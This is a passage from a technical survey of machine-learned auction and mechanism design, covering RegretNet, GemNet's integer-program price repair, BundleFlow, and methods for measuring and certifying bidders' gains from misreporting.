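When there is only one item, the designer can remove the remaining regret after training. Guo and colleagues discard RegretNet's payment network, repair the allocation so that a winner who raises its bid still wins, and charge each winner the lowest bid that would have won. On correlated bidders, the repaired auctions earned on average 2.7% less than an upper bound that truthful auctions generally cannot reach. A network trained to imitate Myerson's rule, which could be repaired in the same way, earned 0.26% less than the bound.

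### Without payments

Some decisions must be made without payments. In *facility location*, each agent reports a preferred point on a line, and the mechanism places one or more facilities, such as clinics. Each agent wants a facility as close as possible. Suppose five agents want a clinic at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the mechanism chose the average, 0.46, the agent at 0.6 could report 1 and move the clinic to 0.54. Choosing the median, 0.5, removes this incentive, because an agent who lies can only leave the median where it is or push it further away.

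In 2018, Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes adapted RegretNet to this problem by dropping the payment network and replacing revenue with the agents' total distance. They also built MoulinNet, which is truthful by design because it learns generalised versions of the median. Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, tested both networks on five agents with uniform preferences, one weighted five times as heavily as each of the others. The table shows the weighted average distance. A dictatorial rule puts each facility at the point reported by one fixed agent.

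| Facilities | Best dictatorial rule | MoulinNet | RegretNet | RegretNet's regret | Minimum if agents were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.0003 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.063 | 0.0004 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.0009 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

RegretNet's greater freedom did not help here. With four facilities, its average distance was more than twice that of the best dictatorial rule, which is exactly truthful. It had been trained on only 1,000 profiles, but 25,000 were not enough either. In a version where all five agents counted equally, RegretNet still did slightly worse than the best rule that puts facilities at fixed ranks in the sorted list of reports. Thach and colleagues could not tune it thoroughly because of long running times.

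Their own method has a language model write rules as code, much like the auction rules in the previous section. Its best rules usually achieved shorter distances than either network, though some had a little measured regret. Reading the code also revealed that one rule with no measured regret rewarded lying when the agents had different weights, a flaw that testing had missed.

Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026), in *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs*, show that exact guarantees are possible for small problems. They divide the space of reports into pieces, mix simple rules with probabilities that vary linearly within each piece, and check truthfulness everywhere with exact arithmetic. For three agents on a ring, they find a truthful lottery whose expected total distance is at most 1.107 times the minimum. An earlier rule designed by hand guarantees 1.25,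 and they prove that no truthful rule can guarantee less than 1.059.

Researchers have also trained networks for other problems without money. *MenuNet* (2026) covers matching markets and uses menus instead of a penalty, which makes it truthful by construction. *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (2025) covers resource division, where exact truthfulness and maximum fairness are incompatible. Its network allows some gain from lying to make the division fairer, but it must solve an optimisation problem for each allocation.

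### Without assuming honest reports

A designer can also drop the truthfulness requirement and maximise revenue given how bidders would respond to the rules. The designer then has to predict how bids change whenever the rules change. In a first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values, for example, each bidder bids half its value in equilibrium. If the seller made the winner pay twice its bid, bidders would bid a quarter of their values in the new equilibrium, and revenue would stay the same. A designer who assumed that bids would not change would wrongly expect to collect the winner's full value.

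*Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) takes these responses into account in auctions that sell many identical goods over several rounds. In each round, a neural network receives the distribution of bids and the number of goods left, and sets how many to sell and what the winners pay. For each version of the network, an algorithm simulates bidders who adjust their bids over 400 steps until they are close to an equilibrium. The method, called AMID, then calculates how a small change in the network would alter that equilibrium and its revenue, and changes the network accordingly.

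Computing an equilibrium for hundreds of separate bidders would be too slow, so Corecco and colleagues replace them with a continuous population. They prove that the error this introduces shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of bidders. In simulations with about 100 bidders, the predicted revenue was already very close to the actual revenue. AMID saves memory by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them all. For an auction with 25 rounds, this reduced memory use from about 17 gigabytes to 0.8.

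In all three main test auctions, AMID earned more than a plain first-price auction, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain a well-chosen reserve price would have achieved. The method relies on bidders reaching the equilibrium that the algorithm finds. If the rules allow several equilibria, or bidders don't learn in the assumed way, revenue may be lower than predicted. The approximation requires bidders who are interchangeable apart from their private values, so it doesn't suit an auction with a few very different bidders.

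### Common failures in training

If the penalty on regret is too heavy at the start of training, the network may get stuck on an auction with almost no regret and very little revenue. Ivanov and colleagues therefore begin with a loose regret budget and tighten it gradually. A designer who sees low revenue and negligible regret should try a weaker initial penalty before concluding that higher revenue is impossible in that setting.

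Regret tends to grow with the number of bidders. For ten items with uniform values, ALGnet's average regret per bidder was 0.0017 with one bidder, 0.0019 with three and 0.0039 with five. Total regret rose almost twelvefold from one bidder to five, while revenue only doubled. Total regret as a share of revenue is therefore a better measure for a designer than the average per bidder, which understates the increase.

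The designer usually has to train again for each new setting. RegretNet accepts only a fixed number of bidders and items, and learns an auction for one prior. A single RegretFormer can handle several auction sizes. Ivanov and colleagues trained one on ten sizes, from two bidders and three items to three bidders and seven items. It earned 5% more revenue on average than a RegretNet that treated missing bidders and items as zeros, but its regret was more than three times the budget of 0.1%.

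When only the prior changes, continued training may be enough. In a test with one bidder and two items, Rahme and colleagues gradually doubled the range of values, and ALGnet kept adapting because its loss stays the same throughout training. A RegretNet trained only on the original values did not adapt.

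## Learning menus and repairing them with integer programs

Training RegretNet makes lying unprofitable on most profiles but does not rule out profitable lies. A different design rules them out by having a network compute a *menu* of bundles and prices for each bidder, using only the other bidders' bids. The bidder then receives the entry that is best for it according to its own bid.

### One buyer

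With a single buyer there are no other bids, so the menu is a fixed list. For two items with uniform values, the optimal prices are 2/3 for either item and about 0.86 for both. A buyer who values the items at 0.7 and 0.3 gains 0.03 from the first item alone and 0.14 from the pair, so it gets the pair. An honest report always gets the buyer the entry that is best for it, so it can't gain by lying. A free entry with no items guarantees individual rationality.

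RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, learns such a menu. Entry k consists of a probability αₖⱼ for each item j and a price βₖ, so a buyer with values v has utility

u(v) = max{0, maxₖ (Σⱼ αₖⱼ·vⱼ − βₖ)}.

The name refers to Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 theorem. Under this theorem, a mechanism for one buyer is truthful exactly when the buyer's utility is a convex function of its values that never falls and never rises faster than the values. A maximum of linear functions always meets these conditions if the slopes, which are the probabilities of getting each item, are between 0 and 1.

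Training adjusts the probabilities and prices to raise revenue. It needs no regret penalty because the menu creates no regret. As in the gradient search for AMAs, a weighted average of all entries replaces the best one during training only. With 1,000 entries, training took less than ten minutes, and revenue came within 0.1% of the optimum in all five problems with a known solution. For ten items with uniform values, RochetNet earned 3.459, compared with 3.457 from the best single price for the whole bundle. In 2019, Shen, Tang and Zuo extended the approach to buyers with nonlinear utility, using a network called MenuNet.

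### Two bidders who choose the same item

With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on its rivals' bids. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that menus of this kind can describe every DSIC auction, so searching over them excludes none. But a set of menus is an auction only if it satisfies *menu compatibility*, meaning that when every bidder takes its best option, no item is allocated more than once.

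Suppose bidder 1 values item A at 0.7 and item B at 0.6, and bidder 2 values them at 0.8 and 0.3. The seller has computed each bidder's prices from the other bidder's bid.

| Entry | Bidder 1's price | Bidder 1's gain | Bidder 2's price | Bidder 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| A and B | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Bidder 1 does best with the pair and bidder 2 with A, so the seller owes A to both of them.

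Giving each bidder a 50% chance of getting A would bring back the incentive to lie. Bidder 1's chance of getting A would then depend on whether bidder 2 also chooses A. Bidder 2's choice depends on its prices, which depend on bidder 1's bid. Bidder 1 could therefore exaggerate its value for A to make A too expensive for bidder 2.

The seller can change the prices instead. If the seller raises bidder 1's price for the pair from 1.10 to 1.22, bidder 1 gains only 0.08 from the pair and prefers B. Bidder 2 gets A, and the seller collects 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10.

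This new price can depend only on bidder 2's bid, so it applies whatever bidder 1 bids. If bidder 1 valued each item at 0.9, it would still choose the pair at 1.22. That causes no conflict as long as bidder 2 no longer wants anything at its own prices, which now reflect bidder 1's higher bid. The seller therefore needs price changes that work for all of bidder 1's possible values.

### Training the menus

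GemNet, by Wang and colleagues, first trains menus that are nearly compatible and then repairs their prices. Each bidder has two networks that take only the other bidders' bids as input. One produces the bundles, usually 299 of them, each a list of probabilities, and the other produces their prices. In the last menu entry, the bidder always receives nothing and pays nothing.

The training loss is

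−revenue + λ·Σⱼ max(0, Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ·αᵢₖⱼ − (1 − δ)),

averaged over sampled type profiles. Here zᵢₖ is the weight on bidder i's entry k, which is close to 1 for the bidder's favourite entry and close to 0 for the others. The sum over i and k is therefore roughly the amount of item j that the seller has promised. In the example, that sum is 2 for item A, so the penalty on A is about λ. The small margin δ leaves room for the later repair, and λ rises during training.

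Unlike RegretNet, GemNet can be trained without searching for profitable lies. For three bidders and two items, the usual 20,000 training steps took about 15 minutes on one GPU, but clearly beating AMenuNet could take up to a few hours. Wang and colleagues saved versions of the network during training and kept the one with the highest revenue among those whose over-allocation stayed below 0.1% or 0.5%, depending on the auction.

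The repair also requires networks whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change. A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Wang and colleagues limit it by dividing each layer's weights by the layer's largest singular value, which is the most that the layer can stretch its input. For the bundle network, the constant was often between 0.00001 and 0.0001, so the bundles on a menu are practically the same whatever the rivals bid, and only the prices change.

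### The price-repair program

With two bidders, repairing bidder 1's menu is enough. The seller lays a grid over the possible values and solves a separate MIP for each of bidder 2's values on the grid.

Within one such program, bidder 2's values are fixed, and so is the menu that bidder 1 faces. For every grid value vₛ of bidder 1, the seller works out bidder 2's menu and its choice from that menu. Entry k of bidder 1's menu is *compatible* at vₛ if, for every item, its probability plus the probability in bidder 2's choice is at most 1 − δ. The program has three kinds of unknowns:

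- Δₖ, the change in the price of entry k;
- Uₛ, bidder 1's utility from its best compatible entry at vₛ;
- yₛₖ, which is 1 if entry k is that best compatible entry and 0 otherwise.

Bidder 1's utility from entry k after the repair is uₛₖ = Σⱼ vₛⱼ·αₖⱼ − βₖ − Δₖ. The program is to minimise

Σₖ |Δₖ|

subject to these constraints for every grid value vₛ:

- Uₛ ≥ uₛₖ + (1 − yₛₖ)·μ, for every compatible entry k
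- Uₛ ≤ uₛₖ + (1 − yₛₖ)·M, for every compatible entry k
- Σₖ yₛₖ = 1, summing over the compatible entries, with each yₛₖ equal to 0 or 1
- Uₛ ≥ uₛₖ + μ, for every incompatible entry k.

For the entry with yₛₖ = 1, the first two constraints force Uₛ to equal uₛₖ. For every other compatible entry, the first constraint requires uₛₖ to be at least μ below Uₛ, and the second has no effect because M is large (Wang and colleagues use 10). The last constraint makes every incompatible entry at least μ worse than the best compatible one. A solution always exists because the free entry is always compatible and its price stays at zero, so the seller can make everything else too expensive.

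In the example, only B and the free entry are compatible. With μ = 0.02, the last constraint for the pair is 0.10 ≥ 0.20 − Δ + 0.02, so the pair's price must rise by at least 0.12, to 1.22.

With more than two bidders, the seller repairs the menus one bidder at a time. Each bidder's choice must be compatible with the choices that earlier bidders make from their repaired menus and later bidders make from their original ones. If those choices already use up an item, the bidder gets none of it. After the last repair, all the bidders' choices are compatible at every grid point.

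### From grid points to all values

When the real bids fall between grid points, the networks compute each menu from the rivals' exact bids, and the seller adds the price changes stored for the nearest grid point. The two margins ensure that the menus stay compatible there. If neighbouring grid values are ε apart, every bid lies within ε/2 of a grid value for each item. For n bidders and m items with values of at most 1, Wang and colleagues set

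δ = n·ε·Lₐ/2

μ = Lₐ·(m·ε + m·ε²/2) + ε·Lₚ + ε,

where Lₐ and Lₚ are the Lipschitz constants of the bundle and price networks.

The margin μ keeps each bidder's choice the same. Moving from a grid point to a nearby bid changes the utility of any entry by at most μ/2, so an entry that was worse than the bidder's choice by μ cannot become better than it. The margin δ allows for the bundles shifting slightly as rivals' bids change. Each bidder's probabilities can rise by at most ε·Lₐ/2, so the total for an item rises by at most δ and stays within 1.

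The last term of μ, ε, covers changes in the bidder's own values. But if a bidder adds up its values for m items, the entries "everything" and "nothing" can shift by m·ε/2 relative to each other. This equals ε for two items but is larger for three or more, so the designer should use m·ε/2 in larger auctions.

With 100 values per item, ε is about 0.01. If Lₐ is 0.0001, δ is only 0.000001. If prices change at most one for one with rivals' bids, μ is about 0.02.

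The repaired auction is exactly DSIC because each bidder still faces a menu that its own bid cannot affect. The seller computes all the price changes before seeing any bids, so nobody can trigger or avoid a repair by lying.

### From three years to one hour

For two bidders and two items with uniform values, a grid of 100 values per item requires 10,000 programs. Each program covers 10,000 values of bidder 1, with an average of about 55 compatible entries per value, so it has about 549,000 binary variables. Wang and colleagues solved the programs with Gurobi and introduced four shortcuts one after another. The totals in the last column assume the programs run one at a time.

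| Shortcuts used | Programs | Constraints per program | Binary variables per program | Seconds per program | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10,000 | 3.6 million | 548,866 | 9,771 | 3.1 years |
| skip compatible menus | 3,527 | 3.6 million | 548,866 | 9,771 | 1.1 years |
| + keep most choices | 3,527 | 2.6 million | 38,312 | 629 | 26 days |
| + drop unattractive entries | 3,527 | 1,491 | 373 | 2.93 | 2.9 hours |
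| + adaptive grid | 3,527 | 750 | 28 | 1.09 | 1.1 hours |

*Skipping compatible menus* avoids about 65% of the programs, because training has already made the choices compatible at those grid values of bidder 2.

*Keeping most choices* relies on most of bidder 1's choices causing no conflict, even where a program is necessary. For 95% of these conflict-free choices, the program requires bidder 1 to keep its entry, which takes only linear constraints and no binary variables. If the program then has no solution, the seller lowers the percentage by five percentage points at a time until a solution exists.

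*Dropping unattractive entries* works because typically more than 99% of the entries would give the bidder a loss. If the seller only raises prices, those entries stay unattractive and can be left out. Ruling out price cuts sacrifices little revenue. In a test with three bidders and two items, allowing them raised revenue only from 5.021 to 5.027.

The *adaptive grid* is coarser where the bidder has a clear favourite and the networks change slowly. In one example with 900 grid points, Wang and colleagues could remove 95% of them without losing the guarantee.

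Wang and colleagues expect a MIP without a trained starting point to be slow for three reasons. First, three of the four shortcuts depend directly on the trained menus, and the fourth depends on networks that change slowly. Second, the seller could not repair one menu at a time, because there would be no existing choices to work around. A single program would have to find all bidders' bundles and prices together. For two bidders and two items, with 10,000 grid values for each rival and 300 entries per menu, the bundles alone would add 12 million variables. Third, many constraints would multiply two unknowns, which makes them much harder to handle.

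The third reason is that a MIP that maximised revenue at the grid points could do badly between them if the grid were coarse. GemNet's training maximises revenue on randomly drawn continuous values, so the repair only has to keep the price changes small. Wang and colleagues did not test a pure MIP, but they suggest it as worth exploring.

### Revenue compared

The table compares GemNet with two other exactly truthful methods and with RegretNet. The RegretNet column gives the better of the RegretNet and RegretFormer results. Values are uniform between 0 and 1 except in the last row, where their density falls linearly from 2 at zero to 0 at one. Bidders are additive except in the fifth row, where each wants only one item.

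| Bidders, items | Myerson for each item | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet | RegretNet's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
| 2, 5 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 | 0.0015 |
| 3, 3 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 | 0.0018 |
| 3, 5 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 | 0.0110 |
| 2, 10 (one item each) | – | 1.291 | 1.429 | 1.432 | 0.0049 |
| 3, 2 (falling density) | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.0032 |

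GemNet earned more than the other exactly truthful methods in every row. Its lead over AMenuNet was between 1.5% and 3% in the first three rows and larger in the others. RegretNet usually earned more than GemNet, but had some regret.

The slightly lower figure of 0.876 for two bidders and two items comes from Jiang and colleagues. The GemNet paper's text also gives 0.898 for this auction, which must be a mistake because it exceeds the proven ceiling of 0.892.

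The figure of 3.124 for three bidders and five items also looks doubtful. A seller with ten items could split them into two groups of five and run GemNet's auction on each, which would still be exactly truthful and would earn 6.25. RegretFormer earned only 6.121 from three bidders and ten items, even with its looser regret budget. Either GemNet is far ahead of every other method at this size, or the figure is wrong. In the same row, RegretNet earned less than separate Myerson auctions despite having the highest regret in the table, which suggests that its training failed.

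Part of GemNet's advantage over AMenuNet comes from allocations that an AMA cannot produce or that AMenuNet did not find. For example, in a setting with three bidders and three items where bidders 2 and 3 value every item at 0.2, AMenuNet's auction gives bidder 1 the second item even if bidder 1 values it at zero. GemNet's auction avoids this and closely resembles the known optimum for a single buyer.

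The optimal revenue is known for Yao's two-value problem. In seven versions with two to eight bidders, GemNet's revenue fell at most about 0.01% short of the optimum. AMenuNet did much worse in some versions. With two bidders who value each item at 3 with probability 0.3 and at 7 otherwise, it earned 10.29, compared with an optimum of 12.74.

In that version, the price repair also increased GemNet's revenue, from 12.71 to 12.74. Training had found the right allocation but had set some prices slightly too low. A linear program can also solve problems this small, so they test GemNet's accuracy but don't show a need for it at this size.

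### Where the repair stops scaling

The number of programs grows exponentially with both bidders and items. If the grid has k values per item, the rivals' bids have k^((n−1)m) grid points, and each bidder whose menu needs repair may need a program at every point.

| Bidders, items | Rival grid points with 10 values per item | With 100 values per item |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3, 2 | 10,000 | 100 million |
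| 2, 5 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| 3, 3 | 1 million | 10¹² |
| 3, 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |

Suppose that, with three bidders and two items, the repair again required solving an integer program at 35% of the grid points, at 1.09 seconds each. Repairing one bidder's menu on the finer grid would then take about 1.2 years on one machine. A thousand machines could do it in eleven hours, because the programs for one bidder do not depend on each other. With three bidders and three items, the same thousand machines would need about twelve years.

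Each program also covers kᵐ of the bidder's own values. The programs for one bidder therefore cover k^(nm) type profiles in total, as many as an exact linear program on the same grid. Unlike the linear program, the repair splits these profiles into small pieces, skips most of the pieces and produces an auction for continuous values, but it doesn't remove the exponential growth.

A coarser grid needs wider margins. With ten values per item, μ is at least 0.1, so the seller must adjust prices until each bidder prefers its choice by at least that much at every grid point that needs an integer program. These changes can cost a lot of revenue. An adaptive grid helps where bidders have clear favourites, but the seller still needs fine spacing near the values where their choices change.

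Wang and colleagues report results for up to eight bidders and up to ten items, but not for both at once. The eight-bidder auction was a version of Yao's problem with two items, and the ten-item auction had two bidders who each wanted only one item.

### Bids on bundles

The grid grows much faster when bidders have separate values for bundles, as in a *combinatorial auction*. A left shoe and a right shoe are worth more together than apart, so one value per item is not enough. With five items, a bidder can have 31 bundle values, and even two grid values for each gives about 2 billion grid points for a single bidder.

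*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) therefore handles only one buyer, whose menu needs no repair. The menu entries are lotteries over bundles, which are hard to describe. The chance of getting each item does not determine what a lottery is worth to such a buyer, and 50 items form about 10¹⁵ bundles, too many to list a probability for each.

In BundleFlow, each entry is a lottery over a few bundles, usually at most eight. Training has to choose those bundles, but gradient methods cannot jump from one bundle to another. The method therefore represents a bundle as a point with one coordinate per item, where 1 means that the item is in the bundle and 0 that it is not. Training has two stages:

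1. A network learns a flow, described by a differential equation, that carries starting points to points whose coordinates are close to 0 or 1. Rounding then gives a bundle.
2. The flow stays fixed. Training adjusts each entry's price, the starting points of its bundles and the weights that determine their probabilities, so as to raise revenue.

Because each lottery contains only a few bundles, the mechanism can calculate the buyer's expected value exactly and give the buyer the best entry, so it is exactly DSIC.

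Wang and colleagues tested menus of 5,000 to 20,000 entries on a standard set of simulated combinatorial auctions. With 50 to 150 items, BundleFlow earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much as the alternatives, though the upper figure comes from a comparison with a weak version of RochetNet. It earned 11% to 41% more than the best alternative in each setting. With ten items, it earned 3% to 9% less than a menu of fixed bundles with learned prices, because such a menu could list every bundle.

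In one setting with 50 items, revenue fell from 590 to 279 when each menu entry contained one bundle instead of a lottery over two. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that lotteries are important. But a menu of fixed large bundles, also without lotteries, earned 460 in the same setting, so more than half of the drop must come from a poor search for single bundles.

### Menus that accept small violations

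Some applications can tolerate a little over-allocation, so their designers can skip the repair. *MenuNet*, the 2026 method for matching markets, skips it for school choice. It is unrelated to the 2019 single-buyer network of the same name.

For each student, the network takes in the schools' priorities and capacities and the other students' preferences. It returns the probability that each school is open to that student. The student then gets a place at the open school they most prefer.

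Suppose a student values school X at 1 and school Y at 0.6, and the schools are open with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. Listing X first gives an expected value of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.74. Listing Y first gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. In general, swapping two neighbouring schools out of their true order lowers the expected value by the difference between their values, multiplied by both schools' probabilities of being open and by the chance of getting that far down the list, so a false order never helps.

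Training penalises over-enrolment but does not rule it out. The tests allowed the total expected excess over school capacities to reach 5% of the number of students, and a few cases slightly exceeded that limit. Actual enrolment can also differ from expected enrolment. If 1,000 applicants each have a 6% chance of being assigned to a school and the draws are independent, the school's expected enrolment is 60, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 students. Coordinating the draws could reduce this variation without changing any student's chances.

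The tests covered up to 2,000 students and ten schools. Training for 1,000 students took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Compared with random serial dictatorship, in which students choose in random order, students had less reason to envy others with lower priority. Fewer desirable places went unused than under deferred acceptance, the standard method for stable matching, but students' average satisfaction was slightly lower than under either method.

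## Testing a trained auction for profitable lies

If a bidder's menu depends only on rivals' bids, the bidder cannot profit from lying. But a designer who trains RegretNet or a similar network instead has to find out how much a bidder could gain by lying.

### What a search for lies measures

The usual test takes fresh type profiles and runs a more thorough version of the gradient search used in training. It starts from several random reports for each bidder and uses the largest gain it finds as the estimate of regret.

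Regret is the most a bidder can gain by lying, so the gain from any particular lie is a lower bound on regret. Finding a profitable lie therefore proves that the auction rewards lying, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Suppose there are ten items, and gradient search reaches the best lie only if it starts in the lower half of the range for every item. A random start then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, and a search with 1,000 starts misses the lie 38% of the time. A search can also fail because its steps are too small. In plain gradient search, each step changes a report by the step size times the slope of the utility. With a step size of 0.001 and a slope of 0.1, 300 steps move the report by only 0.03.

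These settings have no standard values. RegretNet's evaluation uses 1,000 starts, 2,000 steps and a step size of 0.1. ALGnet's uses 300 starts, 300 steps and a step size of 0.001, and RegretFormer's uses a single start. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested each network with the others' settings. The table shows average regret, multiplied by 1,000, for three bidders and ten items.

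| Search settings from | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

No single choice of search settings is the strictest test for every network. ALGnet's settings find only a quarter of the regret in RegretNet, but in RegretFormer they find almost 14 times as much as RegretNet's much longer search does. You et al. attribute the RegretFormer result to ALGnet's smaller step size, presumably because large steps jump over narrow peaks.

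A more extensive search improves the estimate but can take days. With 300 starts, the estimate for ALGnet rose from 0.00014 after 100 steps to 0.00156 after 300 and 0.00463 after 1,000, then levelled off. For five bidders and ten items, a search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps took 217 hours.

### Searching one item at a time

You et al. propose a way to find good starting points with less computation. For each item, they try 1,000 possible reports while keeping the bidder's other reports truthful. With ten items, this takes 10,000 evaluations per bidder and profile, whereas trying every combination would take 10³⁰. The largest gain from a single item is a proven lower bound on regret. The sum of the gains over all items is a rougher estimate that may be too high or too low.

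Suppose a buyer values each of two items at 0.8, and the seller charges 1.0 for the pair, or 0.6 if the buyer reports less than 0.5 for both. Misreporting one value gains the buyer nothing, so the lower bound on regret and the sum of the per-item gains are both 0, but misreporting both values gains 0.4. If one low report were enough to get the discount, misreporting either value would gain 0.4, and the sum would be twice the true regret.

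You and colleagues therefore use the single-item results only as starting points for a gradient search. One starting point combines the best reports for all items, and each of the others changes the report for one item. With ten items, these 11 starting points were enough for RegretNet and ALGnet. RegretFormer needed another 240, some random and some close to the honest or the combined report.

For ALGnet with five bidders and two items, an exhaustive search found a regret of 0.00039 in 86 hours, while the guided search found 0.00038 in nine minutes. With five bidders and ten items, the guided search took 1.2 hours to match the regret that the exhaustive search found in 217 hours. No one knows the true regret at that larger size, so the agreement between the two searches is weaker evidence.

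The next table compares each network's regret under its original settings with its regret under the guided search. CITransNet also uses public features of the bidders and items. The percentages are RegretFormer's regret budgets.

| Network | Bidders, items | Revenue | Original estimate | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3, 10 | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 3, 10 | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
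| CITransNet | 3, 10 | – | 0.0002 | 0.0048 |
| RegretFormer, 0.1% | 3, 10 | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |
| RegretFormer, 0.1% | 2, 2 | 0.902 | 0.0006 | 0.0217 |
| RegretFormer, 0.01% | 2, 2 | 0.862 | 0.00004 | 0.0183 |

The original estimates held up for RegretNet but not for RegretFormer. In the last row, the new estimate is more than 400 times the original. For ALGnet, the single-item lower bound of 0.0022 already exceeded the original estimate of 0.0016, which proves that the original search missed profitable lies.

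These results weaken RegretFormer's lead in the earlier revenue comparisons. With two bidders and two items, its auction under the tighter budget earns 0.862 with substantial regret, while AMenuNet earns 0.863 and is exactly truthful. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer scores 2.41 on the rule of thumb √P − √R, where P is revenue and R is the original estimate of regret, ahead of RegretNet's 2.31. With the new estimate, RegretFormer's score drops to 1.88.

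A weak search probably does more harm in training than in testing, because training penalises only the lies the search can find. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that even networks trained against stronger searches can overfit to the kind of lie those searches look for. A designer should therefore test with a different search from the one used in training.

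### Averages and worst cases

All the figures above are averages over sampled profiles. In *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions*, Maor Lotan, Talgam-Cohen and Romano (2024) trained a RegretNet for two bidders and three items. Its regret on 10,000 test profiles averaged 0.011 but reached 0.164, and the maximum kept rising as they tested more profiles. If none of 10,000 random profiles has regret above some level, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all profiles exceed it, but the test doesn't limit how large the regret is at those profiles.

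Whether rare large regret matters depends on what bidders know. Regret is defined as the gain from the best lie a bidder could choose after seeing the others' reports. A bidder who doesn't know those reports has to choose one lie for all cases, so its average gain is at most the average regret for its type. But the average regret over all types can be small even when one type gains a lot from lying, and bidders know their own types.

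Maor Lotan and colleagues propose cancelling an auction when a second network predicts from the bids that regret will be too high. They use a calibration sample to measure how far the network's predictions fall below the actual regret. If 99% of these shortfalls are below 0.008 and the seller tolerates a regret of 0.035, the seller runs the auction only when the predicted regret is at most 0.027. In the test with two bidders and three items, 94% of auctions met this rule. The highest regret among them was 0.032, and revenue fell only from 1.41 to 1.38.

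The guarantee is that at most 1% of all auctions are both accepted and above the limit. If the rule accepted only a tenth of auctions, up to 10% of those could be above the limit. The guarantee also assumes that new bids come from the same distribution as the calibration sample, and it depends on how accurately the search measured regret in that sample.

Cancelling auctions also creates a new reason to lie. If honest bids would lead to a cancellation, a bidder may change its bid slightly to prevent it and keep its profit. The designer therefore has to measure the regret of the whole procedure, including the cancellations.

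Maor Lotan and colleagues report revenue of 0.92 for their method with two bidders and two items, compared with 0.43 for AMenuNet. AMenuNet earns 0.863 in this setting, so the 0.43 must come from a different one. The 0.92 is above 0.892, the proven ceiling for truthful auctions, so some of it must come from violations of truthfulness.

### Exact regret from an integer program

A MIP can replace the search if the network consists of piecewise-linear parts. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, introduced this test for auctions, adapting it from work on image classifiers. The typical unit in such a network is a *ReLU*, which computes y = max(0, x) from a weighted sum x of the previous layer's outputs. If x always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, one binary variable δ reproduces the unit exactly:

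- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ)

These constraints force y to equal x when δ = 1 and zero when δ = 0. The solver holds the trained weights fixed and chooses one bidder's report to maximise that bidder's utility. The exact regret at that profile is this maximum minus the bidder's utility from reporting honestly. If the solver runs out of time, its upper bound still gives a valid ceiling on regret.

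RegretNet needed several changes before this worked. Its softmax is not piecewise linear, so Curry and colleagues replaced it with *sparsemax*, which picks the set of probabilities closest to the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, whereas softmax gives every score a positive probability. They also replaced the curve that produces the payment fraction with straight segments.

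Individual rationality was harder to keep. RegretNet charges each bidder a fraction of the reported value of their allocation, so computing the payment means multiplying three unknowns: the fraction, the allocation probability and the report. Curry and colleagues either gave these products to Gurobi, which can handle them but slowly, or let the network output payments directly and penalised bidders' losses during training. With the second approach, about 5% of profiles violated individual rationality, by at most 0.0083.

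To speed up the solver, they also trained the network so that more of its units stay on one side of zero for every possible report, because such units need no binary variable.

For two bidders and two items, with individual rationality built in, computing a certificate took 5.8 seconds on average for the first bidder and 7.5 for the second. The first bidder's exact regret averaged 0.013, while a 1,000-step gradient search found 0.008. Across all the main tests, the search found between 53% and 84% of the exact regret on average. A few profiles had regret of about 0.1.

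The largest auction, with three bidders and three items, took 72 seconds per certificate without built-in individual rationality (IR). An auction with two bidders and three items took 161 seconds per certificate. At 161 seconds each, certifying both bidders at 10,000 profiles would take 37 days on one machine.

Networks that a solver can verify may also be worse auctions. Curry and colleagues trained such networks for two bidders and two items, and their average exact regret was 0.011 to 0.017, compared with an estimated 0.0003 for the original RegretNet. Curry and colleagues could not tell whether the new architecture or insufficient tuning caused the higher regret.

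Each certificate also covers only one profile. To find the worst profile, the solver would have to treat the true values as unknowns too. The program would then need a second copy of the network for the honest report and would have to multiply unknown values by unknown probabilities. Curry and colleagues did not attempt this search.

### Training on the violations

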